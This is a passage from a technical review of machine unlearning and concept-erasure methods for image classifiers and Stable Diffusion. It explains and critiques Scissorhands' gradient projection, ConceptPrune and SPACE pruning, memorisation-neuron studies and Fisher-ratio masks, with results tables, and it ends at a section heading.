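Because of the minus sign, training raises the forget loss while lowering the retain loss. The weight λ sets the balance between them. In the classifier experiments, λ ranged from 0.01 to 1, and on CIFAR-10 the accuracy on retained and test images peaked at λ = 0.05.

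With a small λ, a step that lowers the combined loss can still lower the forget loss, and the model then relearns part of what it should forget. Wu and Harandi rule this out with a constraint on every step. Let g_o be the gradient of the combined loss and g_f the gradient of the forget loss. A training step subtracts η·g from the weights, where η is the learning rate and g is the chosen direction. This changes the forget loss by approximately −η(g_f · g), so the forget loss falls whenever the product g_f · g is positive. The method looks for the direction closest to g_o that avoids this:

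minimise ½‖g − g_o‖² subject to g_f · g ≤ 0

The direction has as many entries as the network has weights, which makes the problem look hopeless for a large model. But the solution always has the form g = g_o − v·g_f, where v is a single number that is zero or positive. Finding v is the dual problem:

minimise ½(g_f · g_f)v² − (g_o · g_f)v subject to v ≥ 0

The paper prints this as a maximisation, but this must be a slip because the expression grows without limit as v increases. The minimum is at v* = (g_o · g_f)/(g_f · g_f), or at zero if that ratio is negative.

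For example, if a network has two weights, with g_o = (1, 1) and g_f = (1, 0), then g_o·g_f and g_f·g_f both equal 1, so v* = 1 and g = (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). Subtracting g_o would lower both weights, and lowering the first would reduce the forget loss. The corrected step changes only the second weight, which doesn't affect the forget loss. If g_o were (−1, 1), its product with g_f would be negative, so v* would be zero and the step would use g_o unchanged.

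The constraint also limits the effect of λ. The combined gradient is the retain gradient minus λ·g_f. When the constraint applies, the correction removes everything along g_f, including the λ term, and leaves the retain gradient without its g_f component, whatever the value of λ. So when the retain and forget gradients strongly align, the repair only stops the forget loss from falling. It raises the forget loss only at steps where the gradients align weakly or not at all.

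Wu and Harandi adapted this projection from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on new tasks without it getting worse at old ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used it in 2017 to prevent each new step from raising the loss on earlier tasks. Scissorhands reverses the inequality so that no step may lower the loss on the forget set.

The guarantee is only approximate, because it assumes very small steps and in practice each gradient comes from a batch of images rather than the whole set. The optimiser can also break it. Wu and Harandi train Stable Diffusion with Adam, which rescales each entry of the step separately. Suppose g_f = (1, 1) and the projection returns g = (1, −1), so their dot product is zero, as required. If Adam then shrinks the second entry to a tenth of its size, the step becomes (1, −0.1), the dot product becomes 0.9, and the forget loss falls despite the projection.

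The repair trains every weight, including the 90% or more that were not reset. The score therefore determines only which weights are reset. SalUn, by contrast, freezes the weights it doesn't select, so they keep their old values. Wu and Harandi present this difference as deliberate, since they aim to "destroy" the key information and then relearn with the whole model. The projection is the main safeguard against the model relearning the concept in weights that were never reset.

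Software called Scissorhands may work differently from the method itself. The defaults RamailoTech documents turn the projection off and train only the cross-attention layers. Benchmarking the package with those settings would test the reset followed by a restricted form of fine-tuning.

Later researchers have focused on the conflict between the forget and retain gradients. *MUNBa* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) balances forgetting against retention using Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory for dividing gains. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) tries to steer the model towards weights where the two gradients conflict less, instead of correcting each step after a conflict appears.

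### Results on classifiers

When Wu and Harandi removed the projection in the CIFAR-10 test, the average gap rose from 1.62 to 2.92. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from 95.40% to 98.14%, compared with 94.81% for the retrained model, while accuracy on retained images improved slightly, from 98.93% to 99.73%. So the reset had not permanently removed the model's fit to the forgotten images. Repair without the projection restored much of it, even though the training loss still included the term that pushes the forget loss up.

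Wu and Harandi did not test the connection sensitivity score in this way. They published no run that reset a random tenth of the weights, chose the weights with SalUn's gradient score, or skipped the reset. Their experiments therefore support the whole procedure, and the projection in particular, but not the claim that connection sensitivity finds the right weights.

The Scissorhands paper compares the method with SalUn on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The table shows the average gap to retraining after each method forgot a random 10%, 20% or 50% of the training images, where lower is better.

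| Dataset | SalUn, 10% | Scissorhands, 10% | SalUn, 20% | Scissorhands, 20% | SalUn, 50% | Scissorhands, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.15 | 1.62 | 1.63 | 1.57 | 2.18 | 3.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.45 | 4.11 | 9.33 | 4.80 | 8.54 | 15.08 |
| SVHN | 3.99 | 1.43 | 3.91 | 3.04 | 2.66 | 3.21 |

Scissorhands came closer to retraining than SalUn with the two smaller forget sets, but SalUn came closer with the largest, which contained half of the training data. SalUn's lead there was largest on CIFAR-100, where it kept 98.89% accuracy on the retained images while Scissorhands fell to 84.64%. With a forget set that large, the two gradients probably have a lot in common, so removing the shared part would take away much of what the repair needs.

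The CIFAR-10 comparison at 10% also depends on whose SalUn run is used. Fan and colleagues reported an average gap of 1.15 for SalUn, better than Scissorhands' 1.62, in the same kind of test and with a retrained model that scored almost the same on all four measures. The larger difference on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain by tuning alone, though Scissorhands forgot too much there, with 68.76% accuracy on the forgotten images against 75.13% for the retrained model.

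Forgetting people is closer to concept erasure than forgetting a random sample is. Wu and Harandi trained a classifier to recognise 307 people in CelebAMask-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs. When they removed a tenth of the people, SalUn and Scissorhands performed almost equally, with average gaps of 2.93 and 2.82. When they removed half, the classifier still identified 54.90% of the forgotten images after SalUn, but only 0.76% after Scissorhands. Scissorhands' test accuracy was 81.64%, about nine points below SalUn's and six below the retrained model's.

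On the easy task of forgetting one class of house numbers, the version of Jia and colleagues' method that penalises large weights during fine-tuning had the smallest gap, 0.77. It does not score weights on the forget set. Scissorhands had a gap of 1.21 and SalUn 1.41, and all three methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero.

### Relearning, and the charge against random labels

Wu and Harandi object to SalUn mainly because it trains on the forgotten data with random labels. They cite research showing that a network can learn from randomly labelled data, and argue that SalUn may retain information about the forgotten images while assigning them wrong labels. A classifier has to learn something about a particular photograph to give it a wrong label.

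Some of the paper's results support this. On CIFAR-100, the membership inference attack gave SalUn's forgotten images a score of 74.66 for looking unseen, compared with 50.22 for the retrained model. SalUn's forgotten images looked less familiar than images never used in training, which could reveal that someone had asked for their removal. Scissorhands scored 42.42, which is closer to the retrained model's score but below it.

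The criticism applies less directly to image generators. SalUn's version for diffusion models trains the model to treat the unwanted prompt like a chosen substitute, rather than using random labels. Scissorhands uses the forget set to compute g_f at every repair step, so its final weights also depend on the forgotten data.

Wu and Harandi's strongest evidence is a relearning test on classifiers. They made each classifier forget a tenth of the images, then counted the epochs of fine-tuning it took to regain the original classifier's 100% accuracy on those images. SalUn's classifier took an average of 24.25 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 41.50 on CIFAR-100. Scissorhands' classifier had not reached 100% after 200 epochs on either dataset.

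The difference is large, but its meaning is less certain. SalUn's CIFAR-10 classifier started from 98.07% accuracy on the forgotten images and Scissorhands' from 95.40%, so SalUn had less ground to recover. A target of 100% also lets a few difficult images determine the result. Most importantly, the retrained model has no figure for comparison. If a network that never saw the images needed 60 epochs, a result above 200 would suggest that Scissorhands had made them unusually hard to learn, rather than producing a model that behaves as if it had never seen them. The original CIFAR-10 classifier trained for 182 epochs, although its initial learning rate was 100 times higher than in the relearning test.

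Scissorhands also took about 2.4 times as long as SalUn on CIFAR-10 (18.2% of the time needed for retraining, against 7.5%), though memory use was almost the same. Wu and Harandi attribute the extra time to fine-tuning the whole network instead of selected weights. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because freezing half of the weights saved no time in Fan and colleagues' tests. Computing two separate gradients at each repair step probably accounts for more of the extra time.

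### Results on Stable Diffusion

To erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wu and Harandi generated about 400 images from the prompts "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" as the forget set, and about 400 from "a person wearing clothes" as the retain set. They trained Scissorhands and SalUn for five epochs with 16 images per batch. If an epoch is one pass through the forget set, each run took about 125 steps, a quarter as many as SalUn's original run.

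The 125-step run leaves little room for repair. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Adam would normally move a weight by no more than about 0.001 in that time, so a reset weight would stay close to its random value. Either small changes to many weights compensated for the reset, or the reset was too mild to need much repair. It is hard to tell which, because Wu and Harandi do not say what share of Stable Diffusion's weights they reset.

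The researchers tested Scissorhands and SalUn with 1,000 images from the four training prompts and with the 4,703 I2P prompts. NudeNet found no exposed sensitive content in either method's images from the training prompts. On I2P, Scissorhands had fewer detections of feet, and SalUn had fewer of female breasts and genitalia. NudeNet flagged nine of Scissorhands' images for exposed female breasts, but seven of those were false positives, as were all the images it flagged for female genitalia. Both methods produced far less nudity than Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered nudity out of its training data.

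Even so, Wu and Harandi list incomplete erasure among the method's limits. They add that selective deletion could bias a model, that someone could use the method to remove concepts maliciously, and that forgetting and image quality remain hard to balance in Stable Diffusion.

Scissorhands reports image-quality figures for nudity erasure, which Fan and colleagues did not. On COCO-30K, a set of 30,000 captions of everyday photographs, Scissorhands had a better FID than SalUn (19.45 against 25.06). It also had a better CLIP score (30.73 against 28.91), meaning its pictures matched their captions more closely. When erasing an Imagenette class, both methods reached 100% unlearning accuracy. Scissorhands had the better FID (1.09 against 1.49), but SalUn had the better CLIP score (31.92 against 31.02).

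There are no scores for the unmodified model to compare these with, so we cannot tell how much each erasure reduced image quality. Scissorhands also tested SalUn with a shorter training run than the SalUn paper used. A shorter run should generally do less damage to unrelated pictures, though, so it does not readily explain SalUn's worse result.

Scissorhands kept better image quality than SalUn on the everyday captions, even though SalUn left half of the U-Net untouched while Scissorhands overwrote some weights with random values and allowed all weights to change. Both used a retain set that showed only clothed people. This suggests that the training loss and the constraint on each step can matter more for protecting other content than the number of weights a method leaves unchanged.

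## ConceptPrune and later sparse edits: changing selected weights without fine-tuning

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) sets the weights it selects to zero and does no training afterwards. It removed styles, objects and nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by zeroing about 0.12% of the weights, which is roughly one million in the U-Net. SalUn, by default, lets half of the network's weights change.

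### How ConceptPrune selects weights

Each transformer block in the U-Net contains a feed-forward network, which processes every position of the latent separately. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of these networks. Each has two linear layers, and ConceptPrune edits only the second. Earlier erasure research had concentrated on attention, but studies of language models had found feed-forward neurons whose activity tracked particular tasks. Chavhan and colleagues expected something similar in image generators.

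The score comes from Wanda, a pruning method for language models, and needs no gradient:

score of weight (i, j) = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Hⱼ‖

Weight (i, j) connects input j of the layer to output i. ‖Hⱼ‖ measures the strength of that input as the square root of the sum of its squared values over all prompts and positions. A weight scores highly when it is large and receives strong input, so the score estimates how much the weight contributes to the layer's output. That contribution may still have little effect on the picture, since later layers can cancel it. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores, while ConceptPrune deletes those with the highest.

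To filter out weights that matter to every picture, Chavhan and colleagues run pairs of prompts from the same starting noise, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" (the concept prompt) and "a cat" (the reference prompt). At each denoising step, they select a weight only if its score on the concept prompts is in the top k% of its row (the weights that feed the same output) and higher than its score on the reference prompts. The table shows an invented row of four weights, with k set to 50%.

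| Weight | Value | Input with concept | Input without | Score with concept | Score without | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | kept |
| 2 | −0.20 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.80 | 0.80 | deleted |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.72 | kept |
| 4 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | kept |

Weights 1 and 2 score highest with the concept, but weight 1 scores even higher without it, so only weight 2 is pruned. Weight 4 is kept even though its input triples, because the weight itself is very small.

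The second test only checks whether the input is stronger with the concept, by any margin, because the size of the weight is the same in both scores and cancels out. If the input to weight 1 had been 1.9 without the concept instead of 2.5, ConceptPrune would have deleted the weight even though it would contribute almost as much to ordinary cats as to cats in Van Gogh's style.

Sampling takes 50 steps, and the final mask combines the selections from roughly the first ten. A weight selected at any of those steps is set to zero at all 50 steps and for every prompt. Chavhan and colleagues set k to 2% for styles and objects and 1% for nudity. They needed 5% and the first 20 steps to swap the gender of people in images. The selected weights make up less than 3% of the edited layers. Because the early steps were enough, they suggest that styles and objects take shape early in sampling, before the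 fine detail.

The choice of reference prompts also affects which weights are selected. To erase parachutes, Chavhan and colleagues compared prompts like "a parachute in a garden" with "a garden". The difference between the two prompts includes whatever the model does to place any object in a garden, so the mask may include weights the model also uses for other objects.

### What ConceptPrune erased

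To test style erasure, Chavhan and colleagues wrote 50 prompts for each of five painters, with each prompt naming a painting and its artist, and measured how well the generated images matched the prompts. They measured general image quality on COCO-30K. The table shows averages over the five painters. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) rewrites cross-attention weights with a formula, and Concept Ablation is a fine-tuning method.

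| Method | CLIP score on the painter's prompts (lower is better) | COCO FID (lower is better) | COCO CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 42.1 | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 34.1 | 15.9 | 30.7 |
| UCE | 32.8 | 15.7 | 31.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 32.4 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 28.4 | 20.9 | 29.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 26.9 | 16.9 | 29.9 |

ConceptPrune produced the images that matched their prompts least, but it also somewhat reduced general image quality. A low match is ambiguous, though, because it also occurs when the image loses the painting's subject. The COCO figures also don't measure whether erasing Van Gogh's style affected Monet's.

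Unmodified Stable Diffusion produced nudity for 796 of the I2P prompts and the pruned model for 47, a drop of 94.1%. Erased Stable Diffusion reduced the number by 88% and UCE by 85.6%. For the ten Imagenette classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.8% of images after ConceptPrune, 2.7% after UCE and 12.5% after Erased Stable Diffusion. Average accuracy on the other nine classes was almost the same for ConceptPrune (80.4%) and UCE (80.2%), but ConceptPrune's accuracy ranged from 72.8% to 98.6% depending on which class it erased. Erasing the English springer also removed a few related dog breeds.

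These results were strong for 2024, and the method needs only forward passes through the model. The best evidence that the choice of weights mattered is a test in which Chavhan and colleagues reversed the mask. When they deleted the weights whose scores were lower with "Van Gogh" in the prompt, the pictures kept the style and lost the object. They showed this only in sample images and did not compare their mask with a random one of the same size.

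It is also unclear whether the same layers would work in a newer generator. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this indirectly on FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer with 12 billion weights. The method kept the original weights and trained an on/off switch for each neuron, using 20 prompts and a loss computed on the finished image. Before the edit, a detector found nudity in 64% of the test images, and FID was 40.4. With switches only in the feed-forward layers, the detector still found nudity in 58%, and FID rose to 65.3. When switches were added to the normalisation layers, which rescale activations, the detector found nudity in 4%, and FID was 41.3.

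Switching off neurons only in FLUX's feed-forward layers worked poorly. Part of the failure may come from settings that Zhang and colleagues had tuned for the combination of layers. Otherwise, it would be odd that switching off neurons in more layers did less damage.

ConceptPrune has been tested only on the first generation of Stable Diffusion, according to a survey in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues' method selects whole linear layers whose activity over the course of sampling does not correlate between the concept's prompt and an empty one, then fine-tunes them. They criticise earlier work for focusing on finding the right components and too little on what to do with them afterwards.

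### SPACE: zeros in the cross-attention weights

Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, add sparsity to UCE. UCE treats each key or value matrix in cross-attention as a map from prompt vectors to outputs. Let W° be the original matrix, c the vector of a concept to erase, c* the vector of a harmless substitute ("art", for a painter's style) and p the vector of a concept to keep. UCE chooses the new matrix W that minimises

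L(W) = ‖Wc − W°c*‖² + λ₁‖Wp − W°p‖² + λ₂‖W − W°‖²

with the first two terms summed over all the listed concepts. The first term makes the model respond to "Van Gogh" as it did to "art". The others hold the kept concepts and the matrix as a whole near their old values. Because every term is a square, algebra gives the minimum in one step, without running the U-Net. SPACE adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

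J(W) = L(W) + λ · Σ|wᵢⱼ|

The absolute value has a kink at zero, so the one-step formula no longer works. Novello and Tonello instead use an iterative procedure, usually with 1,000 rounds. Each round takes a step of size γ down the gradient of L, which has a short formula, and then moves every weight towards zero by λγ, setting any weight that would cross zero to exactly zero. Momentum from the previous round speeds this up. The objective is convex, so the procedure converges to a single best solution.

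SalUn's soft thresholding pulls weights back toward their original values, while SPACE uses the same operation to pull them toward zero. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) is a larger successor to version 1.5, with 340 million key and value weights instead of 19 million. In SDXL, SPACE sets 80–90% of these weights to zero, and the compressed file of edited weights shrinks from 630 to 188 megabytes.

The added penalty does not depend on the concept being erased. For a weight that none of the listed prompts involve, only λ₂(w − w°)² + λ|w| applies, and its minimum lies λ/(2λ₂) closer to zero than the original value w°. With the settings for styles (λ = 0.0225 and λ₂ = 1), the shift is about 0.011, so a weight of 0.05 shrinks to 0.039 and any weight with magnitude below 0.011 becomes zero. This is only a rough guide, because real prompt vectors involve the whole matrix. Still, SPACE probably deletes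 many weights because they are small, regardless of their connection to Van Gogh.

The results on SDXL are consistent with this interpretation. The table shows the percentage of images that CLIP still assigned to each style after an edit meant to erase only Van Gogh. SPEED is another closed-form method, designed to interfere less with other concepts.

| Method | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Watercolour | Hokusai | Warhol |
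|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified SDXL | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| SPEED | 92 | 94 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| UCE | 86 | 94 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| Concept Ablation | 76 | 88 | 82 | 96 | 100 | 92 |
| SPACE | 72 | 88 | 58 | 92 | 100 | 74 |

SPACE reduced Van Gogh's style the most, though CLIP still recognised it in 72% of the images. Picasso's style, which the edit should have preserved, fell further, to 58%. Novello and Tonello say that SPACE has the best trade-off between erasure and preservation, but on these figures Concept Ablation erased almost as much and did far less damage to Picasso's and Warhol's styles. Concept Ablation took 17 minutes, while SPACE took less than two. The side effects also vary between edits. When SPACE erased Van Gogh and Monet together, recognition of Picasso's style stayed at 92%.

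SPACE did better on nudity. On 142 I2P prompts, NudeNet flagged 61 images from the unmodified SDXL, 37 after UCE, 23 after RECE (an iterative version of UCE) and 16 after SPACE. NudeNet's labels include feet, bellies and armpits, and it found only five exposed breasts, genitals or buttocks in SPACE's images. However, SPACE and UCE were given different instructions, because each worked best with its own. SPACE replaced "nude woman" with "woman with clothes", while UCE targeted "nudity".

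On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of images with nudity fell from 67% to 21% with a moderate penalty and to 3% with a strong one. The share was 39% with UCE, 24% with Scissorhands and 18% with RECE. A stronger penalty also lowers image quality. On Juggernaut-XL, a variant of SDXL, raising the penalty weight λ from 0.025 to 0.04 cut the flagged images from 48 to 19 but nearly tripled the distance between the edited model's other images and the original's.

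Novello and Tonello make a good case that the zeros cause the erasure. With λ set to zero, the same 1,000 rounds left Van Gogh's style in place, and giving more weight to UCE's erasure term ruined the pictures before it removed the style. They think a dense edit spreads tiny changes over a huge matrix, while the penalty concentrates larger changes in fewer weights. A simpler possibility is that deleting most of the cross-attention weights weakens the model's response to many prompts, especially those for styles. To separate these explanations, someone would have to delete the same share of small weights with no erasure term and check whether the Van Gogh and Picasso styles still disappear.

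The sparsity level settles early in the run, but a model stopped then draws the kept styles badly. The later rounds restore those styles using only the weights that remain, so SPACE has a kind of repair stage, as Scissorhands does. For objects and celebrities, Novello and Tonello found that erasure often worked without sparsity. They suggest that an object occupies one well-defined part of a picture, while a style affects all of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods that depend on separate cross-attention layers can't be used on newer generators such as FLUX, which don't have them.

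### Whether the deleted weights held the content

If a pruned model no longer draws Van Gogh's style on request, the deleted weights may have stored the style, or they may have linked the words to a style that the rest of the network can still produce. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart for a concept, because no single picture is its correct reproduction. Memorised training images are easier to study because researchers can compare each output with the original. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training images almost exactly from their captions, whatever noise it starts from.

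In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) traced such copying to individual neurons in the cross-attention value layers. For each of 500 captions known to trigger it, they looked for neurons that activated unusually strongly compared with ordinary prompts, and switched off more and more of them until the copying stopped. They measured copying by how similar the first denoising step was across different starting noises. Then they switched the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and counted only those that brought the copying back as responsible.

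The lists were short, with a median of four neurons for images that the model copied exactly. Five or fewer neurons accounted for two thirds of these images, and a single neuron accounted for 28. Switching off the listed neurons reduced a similarity score between the output and the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Image quality on ordinary prompts stayed about the same even with 750 neurons off. The comparison with random neurons is stronger evidence that careful selection matters than anything in the ConceptPrune paper.

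But two of these neurons were involved in 17% of the exactly copied images, one for pictures of people and the other for podcast covers. It is hard to see how one neuron could hold the details of many different pictures. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out.

*Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted* (Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) applied ConceptPrune's score to memorisation, in the same feed-forward layers. The researchers drew ten sets of ten memorised captions, computed a mask from each set, and used it to delete about 1% of the weights in those layers. The masks overlapped heavily, and each reduced copying for captions outside its own set. The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a dataset with 100 images repeated 50 times. A detection procedure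 found that the model had memorised eight of those images before pruning and none after.

Chavhan and colleagues conclude that memorisation occupies a small shared region of the model. But a mask computed from ten captions also stopped the model from copying pictures that weren't used to choose the mask. We would expect this if the deleted weights do something common to memorised prompts, such as amplifying an unusually strong response to the text, so it is weak evidence that those weights contain the pictures.

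Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding Dori*. Several of them also worked on *Finding NeMo*, and the new paper largely revises that paper's conclusion. They pruned the models with both methods, then altered the numerical text representation that the U-Net receives, instead of typing captions, and checked whether any version still led to the training image. They counted an image as copied if at least one of ten outputs closely matched it.

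| Model and edit | Images copied from the original caption | Images copied from altered text representations |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 98% | – |
| 1.4, NeMo's neurons removed | 20% | 99% |
| 1.4, feed-forward weights pruned | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, unmodified | 100% | – |
| 2.0, NeMo's neurons removed | 6% | 100% |
| 2.0, feed-forward weights pruned | 0% | 53% |

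Kowalczuk and colleagues checked whether a flexible enough search could produce the pictures even if they weren't stored in the weights, by searching for training images that the model had not memorised. The same amount of searching reproduced almost none of these images, and reliable copies took about ten times as much. So most of the memorised pictures were still in the pruned models. Pruning 10% of the feed-forward weights instead of 1% removed them, but badly damaged the model's other output.

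Kowalczuk and colleagues present three findings against locality. First, they found 100 text representations that were scattered widely across the space of possible inputs but all produced the same memorised image. Second, the internal activations from these representations differed from one another about as much as those from the captions of different memorised images. Third, when they recomputed the pruning masks from each representation, the masks for one image agreed no better than the masks for different images. For the feed-forward method, the overlap (weights in both masks divided by weights in either) was below 0.6 in most layers.

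An overlap in that range isn't low in absolute terms, since two random masks that each select 1% of a layer would overlap by only about 0.005. Chavhan and colleagues saw high overlap between different images and inferred a shared location, while Kowalczuk and colleagues saw no extra overlap within a single image and inferred that there was no location. These findings are compatible because both methods seem to find weights that many memorised prompts rely on, and neither finds weights specific to one picture.

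Kowalczuk and colleagues then fine-tuned every weight in the U-Net, training the model to produce similar but different images from the altered representations. Afterwards their search could recover only 2% of the memorised images from version 1.4 and 6% from version 2.0, and FID on version 1.4 improved slightly. They conclude that removal has to act on the whole model. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the training also used the altered representations, which the pruning methods did not use. Applying the same training to only selected weights, using a mask, would show whether the improvement came from changing every weight or from training on the altered representations. The closest test they ran was fine-tuning with small add-on matrices (LoRA), which failed.

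### From single images to concepts

Kowalczuk and colleagues warn that removing memorised images is a different problem from erasing concepts. Removing a memorised photograph of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, whereas erasing the concept should stop it drawing any. In their tests, Erased Stable Diffusion and Concept Ablation, two fine-tuning methods designed to erase concepts rather than memorised images, left 98% and 97% of the memorised images recoverable. A mask's failure to remove memorised images therefore doesn't prove that the same kind of mask fails to erase concepts.

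Successfully deleting a concept is limited evidence that the deleted weights stored it. ConceptPrune uses the same score on the same layers as the feed-forward mask in the table, and deletes a similar share of their weights. That mask also appeared to work perfectly as long as the researchers typed the original captions. ConceptPrune's drop from 796 nude images to 47 was likewise measured with typed prompts, and pruning could have produced the same drop by cutting only the link between the words and the pictures. Separate experiments are needed to test how easily pruned concepts return.

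A concept is probably also less local than a single image. In the *Finding NeMo* experiments, images that the model copied only in part, with varying details, involved a median of 21 neurons instead of four, and about a third of them involved 50 or more. A concept varies far more than these partial copies do. Nudity also overlaps heavily with pictures of clothed people, so a mask that removed everything the model uses to generate nudity would damage those pictures too.

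## Masks that also account for what should be kept

SalUn and Scissorhands score weights on the forget set alone, so a weight that matters for every picture can rank as highly as one that matters only for the unwanted concept. Some later methods also use the retain set to try to tell the two apart.

Suppose weights A and B both have a gradient of 0.6 on every image in the forget set, but their gradients differ on the retain set. SalUn scores them equally.

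| Weight | Average squared gradient, forget set | Average squared gradient, retain set | Forget ÷ retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.04 | 9 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.5 |

The average squared gradient is the diagonal Fisher information, and it roughly measures how sharply the loss curves as the weight changes. In a well-trained model the average gradient on the retain set is close to zero, so moving a weight by d raises the retain loss by about ½ × curvature × d². Moving either A or B by 0.1 in the direction that raises the forget loss increases that loss by about 0.06. The retain loss rises by 0.0002 for A and 0.0036 for B, so changing B does 18 times as much damage for the same amount of forgetting.

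### Comparing forget and retain importance

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, select weights by the ratio in the last column:

mask = 1 where F_f / F_r ≥ γ, and 0 elsewhere

F_f and F_r are a weight's diagonal Fisher information on the forget and retain sets, computed once at the original weights. The method uses a γ of 1 for its main classifier tests and 3 for diffusion models, so its diffusion mask would select A and leave out B. SalUn's median threshold always lets half of the weights change, whereas here the number of weights depends on the data. Forget It All, a method for erasing several concepts, also uses a contrastive score. A small classifier experiment has tested a contrastive mask.

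A ratio ignores how large the two numbers are. A weight with 0.0004 on the forget set and 0.0001 on the retain set has a ratio of 4, so the mask selects it ahead of B even though changing it would hardly affect the concept. If the model draws the concept mostly with shared weights like B, the mask freezes most of the weights that erasure needs to change.

The printed formula defines F as the square of the loss gradient, which could mean averaging the gradient over the images and then squaring it. That would make F almost zero on the retain set, where the paper's theory assumes the average gradient nearly vanishes, and the ratio would be meaningless. Fisher information squares each image's gradient before averaging, so opposite gradients don't cancel.

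### Where the ratio comes from

Huang and colleagues derive the ratio from the goal of matching a retrained model. They measure the mismatch between two models' outputs by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and work out which small step in the weights reduces it fastest. The answer is approximately

step = −α · [p_f · H_f H_r⁻¹ (−∇L_f) + p_r · ∇L_r]

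Here α is the learning rate, p_f and p_r are the shares of the training data in the forget and retain sets, and L_f and L_r are the losses on them. The Hessians H_f and H_r are matrices that describe how each loss curves around the retrained model's weights. The first term is gradient ascent on the forget set, in which H_f enlarges the changes that matter most for forgetting and H_r⁻¹ shrinks those that would disturb the retained data. The second term is ordinary training on the retain set.

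The paper offers this as the theoretical support that SalUn lacked, but it supports SalUn only in part, because a mask computed on the forget set alone corresponds to H_f without H_r⁻¹. The ratio mask is also a rough approximation, because it replaces two full matrices with one number per weight, takes those numbers from the original model since the retrained one isn't available, and rounds each ratio to zero or one.

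That derivation measures the size of a step by how far the weights move. Huang and colleagues prefer to measure it by how much the outputs on the retain set change, which puts a further H_r⁻¹ in front of the forgetting term. For Stable Diffusion's U-Net, this matrix would have 860 million rows and as many columns. Their method, SFR-on, approximates its effect by alternating between forgetting and repair:

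1. Forget: θ′ = θ + β · (mask ⊙ ∇L_f)
2. Repair: starting from θ′, train every weight on the retain set for a few steps to reach θ″
3. Update: new θ = θ − α(θ − θ″)

SFR-on computes the repair gradient after the forgetting step, so the correction is largest where that step moved the weights in a direction along which the retain loss changes steeply. The mask applies only to the forgetting step, so the repair can update the whole network. SalUn's mask also freezes weights while the model trains on the retain set.

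Step 1 gives each forget image less weight as its loss rises, so images the model has already forgotten have little effect on the gradient ascent. The weights on all forget images also shrink towards zero over the run. Without some such limit, gradient ascent can keep increasing the loss until the model stops working.

Huang and colleagues set α to 1 in their experiments, so step 3 returns θ″ unchanged. In practice, SFR-on alternates a masked step of gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

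### With and without the ratio mask

The repair already protects weights like B, so the mask may add little. The clearest evidence comes from a CIFAR-10 classifier made to forget a random tenth of its training images. Membership inference here is the share of forgotten images that an attack still identifies as training data. The average gap to retraining also includes accuracy on the forgotten images.

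| Training | Accuracy on retained images | Accuracy on test images | Membership inference | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100.00 | 95.34 | 74.84 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.76 | 87.00 | 77.19 | 4.66 |
| Gradient ascent with mask | 96.95 | 89.99 | 82.18 | 4.29 |
| Weighted ascent | 95.48 | 89.62 | 76.21 | 3.13 |
| Weighted ascent with mask | 96.78 | 90.80 | 74.16 | 2.37 |
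| Weighted ascent and repair | 99.98 | 94.24 | 70.64 | 1.47 |
| Weighted ascent and repair with mask | 99.88 | 94.19 | 72.26 | 1.20 |

When the model did no training on the retain set, the mask raised accuracy on both retained and test images by about three points. It still raised each by more than a point when the ascent weighted its images. With repair, the mask slightly lowered both accuracies, and the smaller average gap came entirely from membership inference. The mask also increased the running time from 2.1 to 2.8 minutes.

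The mask helped only a little with a transformer classifier trained on TinyImageNet. Adding it to weighted ascent and repair raised test accuracy from 83.11% to 84.00%, but also raised accuracy on the forgotten images from 95.51% to 97.02%, further from the retrained model's 85.29%.

Forgetting a random tenth of the images is a poor test of a ratio score. The forget and retain sets come from the same distribution, so most weights should have a ratio near 1, and a threshold of 1 will select many of them because of sampling noise. Changing fewer weights could by itself explain the protection seen without repair. Huang and colleagues did not compare their mask with a random mask of the same size.

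### Results of SFR-on on diffusion models

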